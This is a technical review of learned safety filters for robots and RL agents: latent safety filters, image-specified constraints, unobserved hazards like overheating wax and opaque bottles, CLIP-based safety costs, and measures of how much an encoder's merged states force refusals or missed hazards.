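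Latent shielding needs only one kind of safety information from outside, a signal at each step that records whether a violation has occurred. This is much less than a full dynamics model, but the check is unreliable until the classifier has learned from enough examples. An untrained classifier might label every state unsafe, which would stop the agent from exploring and collecting the data needed to correct it. He and colleagues therefore leave the shield off until the classifier's error levels off, so the agent has no protection early in training. They report less unsafe behaviour over training as a whole, but their method lacks the formal guarantees of earlier shields. Approximate model-based shielding, which followed in 2023, also simulates futures in a world model and blocks actions that lead to predicted violations.

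### How a latent safety filter works

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy introduced *latent safety filters* in 2025. Instead of sampling futures before every action, such a filter learns in advance whether the agent can still avoid harm. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, describe its parts and test it on a robot arm that has to pick up an open bag of sweets without spilling them:

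1. The encoder turns the camera images into a latent z.
2. The latent dynamics model predicts the next latent, z′, after an action a.
3. A failure classifier ℓ(z) returns a positive number if the image looks safe and a negative one if harm has occurred. It learns from recorded images that people have marked as safe or failed.
4. A value function V(z) estimates whether the robot can still avoid failure.
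5. A backup policy picks the action with the highest value, and a switch hands control to it when the robot's own action would make the value too low.

The value function is the solution of

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }.

A bag can be upright, tipped too far to save, or spilled. The classifier gives the upright bag +1 and the spilled bag −1. It also gives the tipped bag +1, because nothing has fallen out yet. Every action from the tipped bag leads to a spill, so the value function gives it min(1, −1) = −1. The upright bag has a value of 1, because the robot can keep it upright by holding still. A check that uses the value function therefore stops the robot from tipping the bag too far, which a check that used only the classifier would allow.

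A safety game works backwards from harm in the same way, but it needs a finite list of states. The latents here have at least 512 numbers each, so a neural network trained by reinforcement learning inside the world model approximates the value function. During training, a discount factor just below 1 ensures that the equation has exactly one solution.

Latent safety filters can handle harms that are hard to capture through positions, such as spilling a bag of sweets or toppling a stack of objects. A rule over positions could define a spill as a sweet lying outside the bag, but predicting the spill is much harder because it takes a model of how a soft bag folds when a gripper lifts one end. A latent filter learns this from recordings. People labelling the recordings only need to recognise a spill, not estimate how close each image is to one.

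The robot in this test used a policy trained on both safe and unsafe demonstrations. Nakamura and colleagues ran 20 trials from each of three starting positions:

| Filter | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switch to the backup policy | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smallest sufficient change | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill but didn't help the robot complete the task more often. It replaced the whole action, including the part that moved the robot towards its goal. The filter in the last row considers thousands of candidate actions and picks the one closest to the robot's own choice that doesn't reduce the value too quickly. If Q(z, a) is the value after action a and a* is the backup policy's action, the condition is roughly

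Q(z, a) ≥ α · Q(z, a*).

With α = 0.85, the robot may give up at most 15 per cent of the best available value in one step. The value network scores 7,600 candidates in about 10 milliseconds.

This only works if the value changes gradually. An ordinary classifier jumps from "safe" to "failed", so nearly all actions look equally good until the last moment. Nakamura and colleagues penalized steep changes in the classifier's output, which required no extra labels. They also trained the value function on both the robot's ordinary actions and the backup policy's.

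The paper proves that the value function can be at most a constant factor steeper than the classifier, provided the dynamics don't pull similar states apart too quickly. This shows that a gradual classifier is sufficient, but the paper also concludes that it is necessary. The experiment is better evidence that it is necessary, because with an ordinary classifier the smallest-change filter stalled as often as the switching filter.

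Nakamura and colleagues give no formal guarantee, because every part of the filter is learned. Without a filter, the robot always succeeded from one of the starting positions, so only the 40 trials from the other positions test safety. The filtered robot had no spills in those 40 trials, which is still consistent with a spill rate of up to about 7 per cent.

### Giving the constraint as an image

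Most latent filters have a fixed definition of failure. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets the user supply a new one as an image while the robot is in use. In the main test, a person steers a robot arm that sweeps small objects across a table. The user provides a picture of the objects in a place where they shouldn't be, and the filter intervenes when the objects get close to that place.

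The program encodes the picture and compares it with the current latent. If the two are similar enough, the current state counts as a failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the forbidden one, so the value function learns to handle many constraints. In one test, AnySafe recognised a forbidden area that lay between two others. The researchers had trained a separate fixed filter for each of those two areas, and neither filter detected the one between them.

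But an image alone doesn't show which of its features makes it forbidden. A photograph of chocolates near the edge of a table also shows the brush, the robot arm and the lighting. Agrawal and colleagues address this by training an extra network, the *projector*, to rate images as similar when the objects in them are in similar positions. They calculated the correct similarity from the car's coordinates for a simulated car, and from the pixel coordinates of the objects' centres for the real table. Position is therefore still a hand-chosen feature, although the filter runs without measuring it explicitly.

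In the simulation, the filter's average accuracy on safe and unsafe states was 94 per cent with the projector and 76 per cent without it. But when Agrawal and colleagues gave the value function and the backup policy only the projector's output, the share of runs that stayed safe fell from 92 to 50 per cent. The training labels depended only on position, so the projector had dropped the car's heading, which the filter needs to steer away. The full version avoids this by using the projector only to compare images and the complete latent for everything else.

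The user also has to decide how similar an image must be to the constraint image to count as unsafe. Agrawal and colleagues set this threshold by conformal prediction, using pairs of images labelled as similar or not. With the setting they used for the real robot, the threshold recognises at least 90 per cent of similar pairs, provided new images resemble the calibration images. This guarantee covers the comparison of images but not the value function, to which they apply the same threshold on the assumption that its errors are small. AnySafe also works only with constraint images like those in its training data, so it may not prevent an entirely new kind of accident even if the user supplies a photograph of one.

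### Harms that the camera doesn't show

Nakamura and colleagues assume that an image always shows whether a failure has occurred. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) tested what happens when it doesn't, and when a failure is visible only once it has happened.

In the first experiment, a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax had to stay at or below 72 °C. The robot's ordinary policy left the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to lift it in time. Kim and colleagues recorded 180 lifts with a colour camera and an infrared camera. They trained one filter on both kinds of image and another on colour images alone. The filter with both cameras lifted the pan before the wax overheated in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter lifted it in only 3 of 20.

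A simple accuracy test would have hidden the problem. A classifier that used the encoded colour images was right in 87 per cent of frames, but about nine frames in ten were safe. Its average accuracy on safe and unsafe frames was only 63 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kim and colleagues also estimated how much of the uncertainty about safety an image removes:

I(Y; X) / H(Y) = (H(Y) − H(Y | X)) / H(Y).

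Here Y is the safety label, X is the image, H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label without the image, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once the image is known. The result was 22 per cent for colour images and 80 per cent for infrared. These are lower bounds, since a better classifier might extract more information from the same images.

The colour-only filter also had trouble learning what to do. In one test recording, its world model predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. Across all the test sequences, the model 15 per cent of the time predicted harm that did not occur.

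In a simulated version, a vehicle starts on a hot surface and has to leave before it overheats. In the colour images, it looks burnt only after it has left the surface. The filter that received only colour images learned to keep the vehicle on the surface, where the damage never became visible. The filter that also received infrared images drove the vehicle off in time.

The remedy for the wax was to use the infrared camera only during training. The world model received colour images but had to predict both colour and infrared images. With the resulting filter, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera.

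This taught the filter what to do but not when. On the infrared brightness scale, where 0.75 marks overheating, the filter with both cameras intervened at 0.70 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The filter that had infrared images only during training intervened at 0.52 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.21. It could learn from the infrared images that lifting a pan cools it, but it couldn't tell from a colour image how hot the wax was.

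In the second experiment, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. The colour camera showed spills clearly, but a full bottle looked the same as an empty one until rice came out. Kim and colleagues recorded the predictions for 50 real spills. In more than half of them, the colour-only world model had put the chance of a spill below 20 per cent. A model that also received data from a touch sensor on the gripper made this mistake once.

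Kim and colleagues made the threshold more cautious and left the world model unchanged. They used the 50 spills as calibration cases and aimed to let through at most 12 per cent of spills, which set the threshold at the sixth-lowest of the 50 predicted probabilities. For the colour-only model this was 2 per cent, so the model had assigned a near-zero probability to about five of the real spills. With the touch sensor, the threshold was 24 per cent.

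| Bottle | Pours allowed, colour only | Pours allowed, colour and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both versions of the check let through roughly the intended number of spills. But the colour-only version allowed pouring from an empty bottle only slightly more often than from a full one, so it had become safer by refusing nearly everything. With the touch sensor, the check allowed most of the harmless pours.

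Kim and colleagues didn't try the training-only sensor with rice. It probably wouldn't have helped much, because a robot can't learn to tell what is in an opaque bottle from a picture of it. A builder in this position has to add a sensor, have the robot test the bottle's weight first, or accept the refusals.

### Vision-language models as the source of the safety cost

Labelling recordings takes time, and few recordings show rare harms. Some researchers therefore use a vision-language model to judge how dangerous each image looks. CORE uses such a model to name hazards, and a person can read and dispute the names. The systems below turn the model's judgement into a number that influences training.

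In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) used CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a caption. They wrote captions describing safe driving and others describing danger, such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The agent received extra reward when the image matched the safe captions. They intended the match with the danger captions to adjust the weight of the collision penalty.

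The danger score had almost no effect on that weight. It was also an average over thousands of steps, so even a perfect detector could not have warned of a particular collision this way. Any benefit must therefore have come from the extra reward. The table shows the share of episodes with a catastrophe, defined as a total collision cost of more than four times the limit:

| Environment | Without CLIP | With CLIP |
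|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Driving, medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Driving, hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Reaching a goal by car | 13.2% | 12.7% |

CLIP helped only in the hardest setting and seemed to do harm in the easiest. Even the improvement is uncertain, because two sets of runs with the same settings differed by about 8 percentage points in the hard environment. The agent trained with CLIP was also less active. In 29 per cent of its episodes it had no collision cost but earned hardly any reward, compared with 5 per cent without CLIP.

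Tetteh and Fleming tested whether the scores gave advance warning of collisions on a simulated race track, but not in the driving environments. They compared the scores at steps shortly before a collision with those at other steps. An AUC of 1 would mean that the score was always higher before a collision, and 0.5 is chance. All the AUCs were between 0.15 and 0.50, so the scores, including the danger score, tended to be lower before a collision.

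A drop in the scores could serve as the alarm instead. The scores reversed in this way reach an AUC of at most 0.68 after adjusting for differences between episodes. Counting the steps since the start of the episode reaches an AUC of 0.61, so the drop adds little.

In a second study, Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*, investigated what causes the drop. They examined the confidence weight that scales the extra reward:

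κ = |2σ(100m) − 1|,

where m is the match with the safe captions minus the match with the danger captions, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Because of the absolute value, an image that clearly matches the danger captions gets as much weight as one that clearly matches the safe ones. This rarely mattered on the race track, where m was positive in 99 per cent of frames from the driver's view.

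The weight began to fall about 20 steps before a collision, even when the researchers compared moments with similar distances to the hazards. But several results suggest that CLIP was not responding to the hazards:

- The drop was 1.37 standard deviations when the nearest hazard was far away. When it was close, the drop was 0.34 and not clearly different from zero.
- Negating the safe captions hardly changed the drop. Captions about unrelated scenes reversed it.
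- A score based only on what all eight captions had in common, with no distinction between safe and dangerous, kept 73 per cent of the effect.

Tetteh and Fleming conclude that the score mainly measures how much the image looks like a racing car on a track. The image looks less like this when the car is going off course, often before it hits anything. If they are right, the score would probably give little warning of an obstacle in the middle of the track. The score also depended on the camera view. On the race track, it dropped clearly only in the driver's view, while in another environment it did so only in the overhead views.

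They then trained new agents in the hard driving environment. The catastrophe rate was 28.1 per cent without CLIP, 19.2 per cent with the normal confidence weight, and 17.6 per cent with the weight fixed at 0.85. The improvement therefore didn't require the weight to vary with the image. CLIP may still have contributed, because in the first study the reward that κ multiplies also came from CLIP.

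CLIP dates from 2021, and newer models may do better. Just using a larger version of CLIP produced a danger score that rose before collisions, but Tetteh and Fleming didn't test whether the hazards caused the rise.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) uses a newer model and more specific questions. For navigation tasks, the model rates each frame on five questions, listed here with their hand-chosen weights: how close the nearest obstacle is (5), whether the robot is heading towards it (4), whether they are touching (5), how much of the obstacle is hidden (2), and how much room the robot has to manoeuvre (3). The program adds up the weighted ratings and converts the total into a safety margin, using one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened.

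This margin replaces the failure classifier in a value function like that of a latent safety filter. Training improves the agent's reward in states the value function classifies as safe, and improves safety in all others. Nothing checks the agent's actions after training. Across five simulated environments, total safety cost was 57 per cent lower on average than with SafeVLA, an earlier method based on a cost limit, and the success rate was 13 percentage points higher.

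On frames shortly before contact in a navigation task, the ratings themselves predicted danger barely better than chance, with an AUC of 0.51. Tayal and Nambi then used a larger model to compare safe and unsafe frames that the ratings had put in the wrong order and to propose new questions. Adding the two it produced, both about how close the obstacle is, raised the AUC to 0.61. In an indoor task with a different set of questions, the AUC over all frames was 0.55.

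Part of the weakness may come from the labels. Every frame of an unsafe episode counts as unsafe, including those long before the accident. The prompt for the indoor tasks also tells the model that the simulator has already detected a violation, which could raise the ratings of harmless frames.

A value function can partly make up for a signal that gives no warning, because it learns which earlier states lead to harm. Tayal and Nambi tested this by replacing the ratings with a plain collision signal. In the navigation task, safety cost fell from 6.9 to 2.8, but success also fell, from 54 to 31 per cent. Both also fell in a task with a robot arm, but both rose when a robot had to fetch objects. The ratings changed the balance between caution and success, but they weren't consistently better than recording collisions.

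### How far chosen features return through the labels

A learned check takes its definition of harm from its labels, and in most of these tests the labels came from quantities that somebody had chosen:

| Test | What counted as harm | Where the label came from |
|---|---|---|
| Latent shielding | Breaking a formal rule over named facts | The environment's state |
| Bag of sweets | Spilled sweets | People looking at images |
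| Nakamura and colleagues' simulated car | Entering one of two circles | The simulator's coordinates |
| AnySafe, simulation | Coming within 0.5 m of the place shown | The simulator's coordinates |
| AnySafe, real robot | Objects close to the place shown | Pixel coordinates of the objects |
| Wax | Temperature above 72 °C | Brightness in the infrared image |
| Rice | More than five grains spilled | The colour image |
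| ShieldVLA | Any violation during the episode | The simulator, plus the weighted questions |

In the wax test and all three position tests, a designer could have written a rule for the harm using the same quantity. The bag and the rice are the clearest exceptions, because a person can recognise a spill without measuring anything. ShieldVLA comes closest to a hand-written check, since its five questions are a list of features with fixed weights.

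However, choosing a feature for the label is less restrictive than making it the check's only input. In a hand-written check, the list of features determines both which harms count and which signs of approaching harm the check can use, whereas a label determines only which harms count. The label for the bag records whether sweets have spilled, but the filter can respond to the angle of the bag or the position of the gripper, even though nobody listed them. The filter in the AnySafe experiment lost this advantage when it received only the information that the position labels had trained the projector to keep. That information left out the heading, and half the runs became unsafe.

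World models reduce this risk because many of them also learn to reconstruct the whole image, so they are more likely to keep details that no label mentions. They can't keep what the camera never recorded, as the wax test shows. Reconstruction also doesn't make the filter avoid a harm that nobody labelled. If the robot knocked over a glass while lifting the bag, the world model might predict the fall accurately, but the filter would allow the movement as long as no sweets spilled.

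A broad label, such as a signal that the bird has lost a life in Road Runner, covers every way to die without anyone listing them. But the recordings still have to contain these deaths, so a network trained only on the first level would be no better prepared for later levels than a designer who had watched only the first.

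## Measuring what is lost when different situations look the same to the check

A warehouse robot drives towards a shelf at 3 metres per second. Its safety check reads two exact features, the robot's speed and its distance to the shelf, but neither records whether the floor is wet. The robot brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry floor and stops in 0.9 metres, but on a wet floor it brakes at only 2 m/s² and needs 2.25 metres.

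Suppose the check decides every tenth of a second. If the robot drives on for one more interval, it gets 0.3 metres closer to the shelf, so driving on is safe from 1.2 metres away on a dry floor but only from 2.55 metres away on a wet one. Between these distances, whether it is safe to drive on depends on the floor. If the designer assumes a dry floor, the check lets the robot drive on at 2.4 metres, and on a wet floor the robot can then no longer stop in time. Assuming a wet floor prevents this but slows the robot down on dry floors too. At 0.9 metres from a shelf, it must have slowed to 1.9 m/s, although 3 m/s would still be safe on a dry floor.

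Every safety check gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input. States that give the check the same input are *indistinguishable situations*, and the technical literature calls a full set of such states a *fiber*. If an action is safe in one of these states and hazardous in another, the check is wrong about at least one of them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, point out that this applies equally to a check that reads a learned latent. A larger or better-trained network after the encoder can't separate two states that the encoder has merged.

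### The trade-off between misses and refusals

Making the check answer at random doesn't avoid the problem. Let p be the probability that the check lets the robot keep driving at 2.4 metres. The check receives the same input on both floors, so p is the same for both. On a wet floor the check allows a hazard with probability p, and on a dry floor it refuses a safe action with probability 1 − p. These two error rates add up to 1 whatever p is.

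Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, extend this to situations that look slightly different. Let δ be the largest difference between the two situations in the probability of any event that the check could observe. It is 0 if the inputs follow exactly the same distribution and 1 if they never coincide. The probability of allowing the action can then differ by at most δ, so

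miss rate + refusal rate + δ ≥ 1.

The opaque bottle in Kim and colleagues' experiment illustrates the inequality. The calibrated check's miss and refusal rates add up to 0.96 with only a colour camera (0.14 + 0.82) and to 0.54 when a touch sensor is added (0.14 + 0.40). These figures are rough, with 50 trials per bottle, but they show that calibration lowered the miss rate only by raising the refusal rate, while the touch sensor reduced the sum of the two.

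Taking more readings helps only if each one contains some information. Suppose a wet floor shifts a noisy reading by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation. If the noise is normally distributed, Wan and colleagues' formula limits δ to at most 0.05 after one reading and 0.5 after a hundred. If the shift is zero, δ stays at zero however many readings the robot takes.

Safe operation is still possible. As Wan and colleagues note, a designer can prevent the dangerous situation, for example by keeping robots out of an aisle while someone mops it. The robot can also restrict itself to actions that are safe in both situations, or switch to a backup policy if no such action exists.

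Another option is to measure the missing quantity. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) compares the speed of a robot's wheels with the speed of its body and relates the mismatch to floor friction. The results suggest that such measurements could help robots identify slippery surfaces, which would give the check a third feature. However, they only cover the floor under the wheels, so they wouldn't detect a wet patch two metres ahead.

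### What the sensors never recorded and what the extractor dropped

Information about the floor can be lost in the camera or in the extractor. If a wet floor looks exactly like a dry one in the camera image, no program can use that image to tell them apart, and the robot needs another sensor. If the image shows a sheen on the floor but the extractor returns only distance and speed, a different extractor can recover the information from the same image. A builder therefore has to find out which has happened before buying a sensor or retraining a network.

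A hand-written extractor drops whatever its designer didn't list, and a learned encoder can also drop information if its training doesn't reward keeping it. In *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026) study world models that learn to predict the next latent rather than the next image. A second training objective keeps the latents spread out, because prediction would be trivial if the encoder gave every image the same latent.

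Toso and colleagues prove that an encoder can score perfectly on both objectives and still discard every unstable part of the system, meaning every part that runs out of control unless corrected. Their proof uses a system whose stable part settles by itself and is unaffected by the unstable part. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can therefore predict it without error, and it can rescale the result to get the required spread. The latent model is then perfectly accurate, but it can't be used to keep the system under control because it leaves out the unstable part.

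A milder version of this occurred in a simulated cart that has to balance a pole. A controller built from a linear approximation of the latent model failed in all ten trials. Two planners that used the same encoders but searched through predicted futures succeeded in at least nine of ten trials, so the latents had kept some information about the pole.

To prevent such losses, Toso and colleagues added a training task in which a network reconstructs the robot's actions from the latents at the start and end of a short sequence. The linear controller then succeeded every time. They prove that, for linear systems, perfect reconstruction forces the encoder to keep everything the actions can change within that sequence. This protects information about a pole's tilt, but does much less to protect information about an obstacle that the robot can't move.

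### Counting the overlap

To measure how much an encoder has merged different situations, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian divide the latents and actions into groups of similar cases, called *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. They group similar cases because two images almost never produce exactly the same list of numbers, so a search for recorded actions with identical inputs and different outcomes would find almost nothing.

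Imagine a log of 95 decisions by the warehouse robot, all at 3 m/s and all to drive on for another tenth of a second:

| Distance to the shelf | Safe | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1.2 m | 0 | 12 |
| 1.2 to 2.55 m | 30 | 3 |
| Over 2.55 m | 50 | 0 |

The three hazards in the middle row happened on wet floors. They share a cell with 30 of the 80 safe decisions, so the overlap is 37.5 per cent. If the check also had a feature for whether the floor is wet, the middle row would split into a dry cell with 30 safe decisions and a wet cell with three hazards, and the overlap would be zero.

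Mootz and colleagues prove that the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a check can refuse if it gives one answer per cell and allows none of the recorded hazards. Let cell j contain aⱼ safe actions and bⱼ hazards. To allow no hazard, the check has to refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, and it refuses all the safe actions there too. Their share of the total is

overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells).

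A check that refuses exactly these cells refuses exactly this share, so no such check can do better.

The overlap depends heavily on the size of the cells. If the whole log were one cell, the overlap would be 100 per cent. If the engineer cut the middle row into 5-centimetre strips, each hazard might share its strip with only one safe decision, and the overlap would fall below 4 per cent, even though the check would still have no information about the floor. A low overlap can therefore mean only that the cells are too small for the amount of data, and a high one can mean that they are too large. The overlap has little meaning alone, but it is useful for comparing encoders on the same data with the same number of cells.

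### Three encoders in a maze

Mootz and colleagues compared three encoders in a simulated maze that Toso and colleagues had also used. A planner steers a ball through a U-shaped corridor to a goal. In each episode, a block fills one of the seven free squares. The encoders receive two successive camera images and the ball's position and velocity, so the block appears only in the images. Each action consists of five pushes and counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. In 3,000 recorded episodes of random actions, 16.8 per cent of the actions were hazards.

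The encoders differ in how they use the safety labels:

- The *planner encoder* belongs to the world model that the planner uses. It learned to predict latents and reconstruct actions, without safety labels.
- The *jointly trained encoder* comes from the same kind of world model, which also learned to predict the safety labels.
- The *safety encoder* is a separate network that learned only from the safety labels and a braking time. Its latent has 20 numbers, compared with 192 for the other two.

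For each latent, the researchers trained the same small classifier and used conformal prediction to set a threshold that should let through about 2 per cent of hazards. They also built 600 *scene pairs*. The two scenes in a pair have the same ball position, velocity and action, but the block is in a different place, so the action is a hazard in one scene and safe in the other.

| | Planner encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Safety encoder |
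|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Scene pairs in one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs with both answers right | 0% | 10% | 86% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards allowed | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block allowed | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |

The planner encoder kept almost no information about the block's position. Moving the block changed the planner latent by about a thousandth of one per cent of the typical distance between unrelated scenes, compared with 88 per cent for the safety encoder. The check on the planner latent gave the same answer to both scenes in every pair, refusing both in 484 pairs and allowing both in 116. It therefore refused 81 per cent of the safe actions and missed 19 per cent of the hazards. The two rates sum to 100 per cent, as Wan and colleagues' inequality requires when δ is zero. The block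 never moves and the ball can't push it, which probably explains why neither of the encoder's training tasks preserved information about it.

Adding safety labels to the world model's training made little difference. Mootz and colleagues trained one model this way, with one fixed weight on the labels, so a larger weight might have worked better.

The check on the planner latent missed more than one in seven of the hazards that the block caused, although its overall miss rate made it look as safe as the other two checks. It met the overall target because these hazards were a small minority, and the ball's position and velocity reveal most collisions with the fixed walls. The conformal guarantee didn't prevent this because it covers only the average over all hazards.

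The safety encoder had the lowest overlap at every number of cells the researchers tried, although the figures moved a lot and the other two encoders changed places:

| Latent cells | Planner encoder | Jointly trained encoder | Safety encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97–100% | 100% | 52–54% |
| 100 | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| 200 | 84–86% | 78–81% | 37% |

They also sorted the actions into nine groups, which divides the 100 latent cells into 900. With 96,000 recorded actions, the average cell contains more than a hundred, and a single hazard puts every safe action in its cell into the overlap. The trained classifier can classify actions in the same cell differently, which is why it could refuse only 30 per cent of safe actions on a latent with an overlap of 96 per cent. The overlap therefore poorly predicts how many actions a real check will refuse.

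In the last test, the planner ran for 150 episodes with each check. The first two columns cover only the 109 episodes in which the goal was reachable, and the last two cover all 150.

| Check | Goals reached | Stopped short | Wall contacts | Block contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 0% | 37% | 11% |
| Full state | 74% | 22% | 3% | 0% |
| Planner latent | 39% | 61% | 1% | 3% |
| Jointly trained latent | 32% | 68% | 0% | 1% |
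| Safety latent | 72% | 22% | 6% | 1% |

With the safety latent, the planner reached as many goals as it did without a check, and far fewer episodes ended in a collision. The checks on the other two latents often stopped the ball for good. The difference in goals is large enough to take seriously, but the differences in block contacts are too small, since 3 per cent is four or five episodes and 1 per cent is one or two. The safety latent also led to more wall contacts than the other two. Its check used a different classifier in this test, one trained together with the encoder, so the latent wasn't the only difference between the checks.

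All these results come from one maze and one world model. The researchers trained the safety encoder three times but each of the others only once. They calibrated the checks on random actions, so the 2 per cent guarantee doesn't strictly cover the actions a planner proposes. The training labels came from an earlier version that ignored contacts during the pushes, whereas the test labels counted them. This affected every encoder, but not necessarily equally.

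### Why the full state does not come out best

Mootz and colleagues trained the same classifier on two more inputs for reference. One was the ball's position and velocity alone. The other was the full state, which adds the block's position and the ball's position relative to it. The table shows the share of safe actions refused when conformal prediction allows different shares of hazards through:

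| Input | 0.2% | 2% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's position and velocity | 84.0% | 55.6% | 36.5% | 8.2% |
| Full state | 60.0% | 25.9% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| Planner latent | 66.8% | 30.2% | 19.5% | 4.1% |
| Jointly trained latent | 64.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Safety latent | 28.0% | 16.1% | 11.4% | 4.4% |

At the 2 per cent level, a check given only the ball's position and velocity rejects 55.6 per cent of safe actions. Adding the block reduces this to 25.9 per cent. Two other results make it doubtful that this difference measures the effect of leaving out the block. The planner latent also leaves out the block, yet its check rejects only 30.2 per cent. The safety latent can't contain more relevant information than the full state, which determines every outcome in this simulator, yet its check rejects only 16.1 per cent.

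The gap arises because the classifier is small and some inputs are easier for it to use than others. Given the full state, it has to compute from raw coordinates where five pushes will take the ball, how far the ball will roll while braking, and whether a wall or the block is in the way. The safety encoder already does much of this computation, because it learned to separate safe actions from hazards. A larger classifier or more training data would probably narrow the gap. A hand-written rule with the exact equations of motion would close it, since such a rule would never refuse a safe action.

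Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give a way to express this. They measure how much an input X tells a particular family V of predictors about an outcome Y:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

The first term on the right is the uncertainty that remains when the best predictor in V has no input, and the second is what remains when it has X. Processing an input can increase *usable* information, even though in ordinary information theory it can never add information about the outcome. Suppose an action is dangerous when exactly one of two valves is open. The valve positions fully determine whether the action is dangerous, but a predictor that can only add up weighted inputs can't use them to separate the dangerous cases from the safe ones. It can do so if it is given a feature that records whether the valves differ. *Bridging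 Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, published in 2026, describes the same effect in learned representations, where a linear predictor can fail to use information stored in a complicated form.

*Move, don't think* (Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues, 2026) provides a second example, in which a simulated humanoid robot learns to dodge balls. The researchers covered the robot with 64 proximity sensors, each of which returns a grid of 64 distances. They deliberately used a small policy network and limited training to 3,000 rounds. With all 4,096 readings, the robot took 2,970 rounds to dodge successfully in 10 per cent of episodes. With only the shortest distance from each sensor, it took 770 rounds, even though it no longer had the ball's direction within each sensor's view. With the ball's exact position, which is three numbers, it took 338.

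A refusal rate, whether high or low, doesn't prove whether an input is missing something. The maze researchers could identify the missing block only because they also counted the hazards it caused and compared scenes that differed only in that block.

### The margin that an omission costs

The overlap counts how many safe actions share a cell with a hazard, but it takes no account of how severe the danger is. Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026), in *Latent Safety Filters*, measure severity instead. Let h be a number that is positive when the true state is safe, such as the distance to the shelf minus the stopping distance. For each input z, pick one of the states that produce it as a reference. The *fiber defect* is the largest amount by which h can fall below its reference value without any change in z:

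D(z) = max [h(reference) − h(x)], over all reachable states x that give the input z.

The mathematical definition uses a supremum because there may be no largest value. In the warehouse, at 2.4 metres and 3 m/s, h is 1.5 metres on a dry floor and 0.15 metres on a wet one. With the dry floor as the reference, the defect is 1.35 metres, and adding this margin to the dry-floor rule gives the wet-floor rule. The defect grows with the square of the speed, from 0.15 metres at 1 m/s to 5.4 metres at 6 m/s, so leaving out the floor condition may be acceptable for a slow robot but not for a fast one.

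A learned check also needs a margin for errors in its dynamics model. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, had already worked out this part. Suppose the true motion of the latent differs from the predicted motion by at most γ, the check's safety value changes by at most L per unit of latent distance, and α sets how fast the rule lets that value fall as it approaches the limit. The total margin is then

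Lγ/α + D,

where D is now the largest defect over all inputs that can occur. Lutkus and colleagues dealt with omissions by counting an input as safe only if every state that produces it is safe. That is correct, but it doesn't show a designer how much each omission costs.

Better measurements reduce some margins but not the fiber defect. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) use a check that evaluates every state consistent with a noisy estimate. In their test, a simulated drone with a hanging load passed through a gate without a collision in all five attempts, compared with one in five when the check used only the best estimate and two in five with a fixed margin. More accurate sensors would shrink the set of states that such a check has to consider, but the extractor would merge a wet floor with a dry one even if every measurement were perfect.

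### When no margin is enough

A margin of 1.35 metres is enough for the warehouse because the wet floor still provides some grip. If the floor could be perfectly slippery, the stopping distance would be infinite. Mootz and colleagues prove that an omission can be just as fatal when three conditions hold together:

1. The missing quantity is hidden. It never affects the check's inputs, either now or later.
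2. It is unstable, so it grows unless something corrects it.
3. The harm is unbounded, meaning that h falls without limit as the quantity grows.

The proof needs only two quantities, x₁, which the check reads, and x₂, which it doesn't. The controller keeps x₁ at zero, x₂ grows exponentially unless it starts at exactly zero, and h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂ for some positive ℓ. If x₂ starts at zero, h stays at 1. If x₂ starts at 0.01 and grows at a rate of 1 per second, with ℓ = 0.5, h drops below zero after about 5.3 seconds, which makes the system unsafe, and keeps falling. The check's input is zero throughout in both cases.

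A *certificate* is a function of the check's input that is never higher than h, so a positive value guarantees safety. Here, h can fall without limit while the input stays at zero. No single number assigned to that input can stay below h, so no certificate exists, however the designer builds the check.

For the same reason, no monitor that reads only the check's inputs and the actions can detect the problem. Recording past inputs doesn't help, because the two histories are identical. Watching for prediction errors doesn't help either, because the model predicts x₁ perfectly. The proof assumes that the controller also acts only on the check's inputs. In a design like Road Runner, where the policy receives the whole screen, it might propose different actions in the two situations. A monitor could in principle use that difference, but it would then depend on the policy that the check is supposed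 to guard against.

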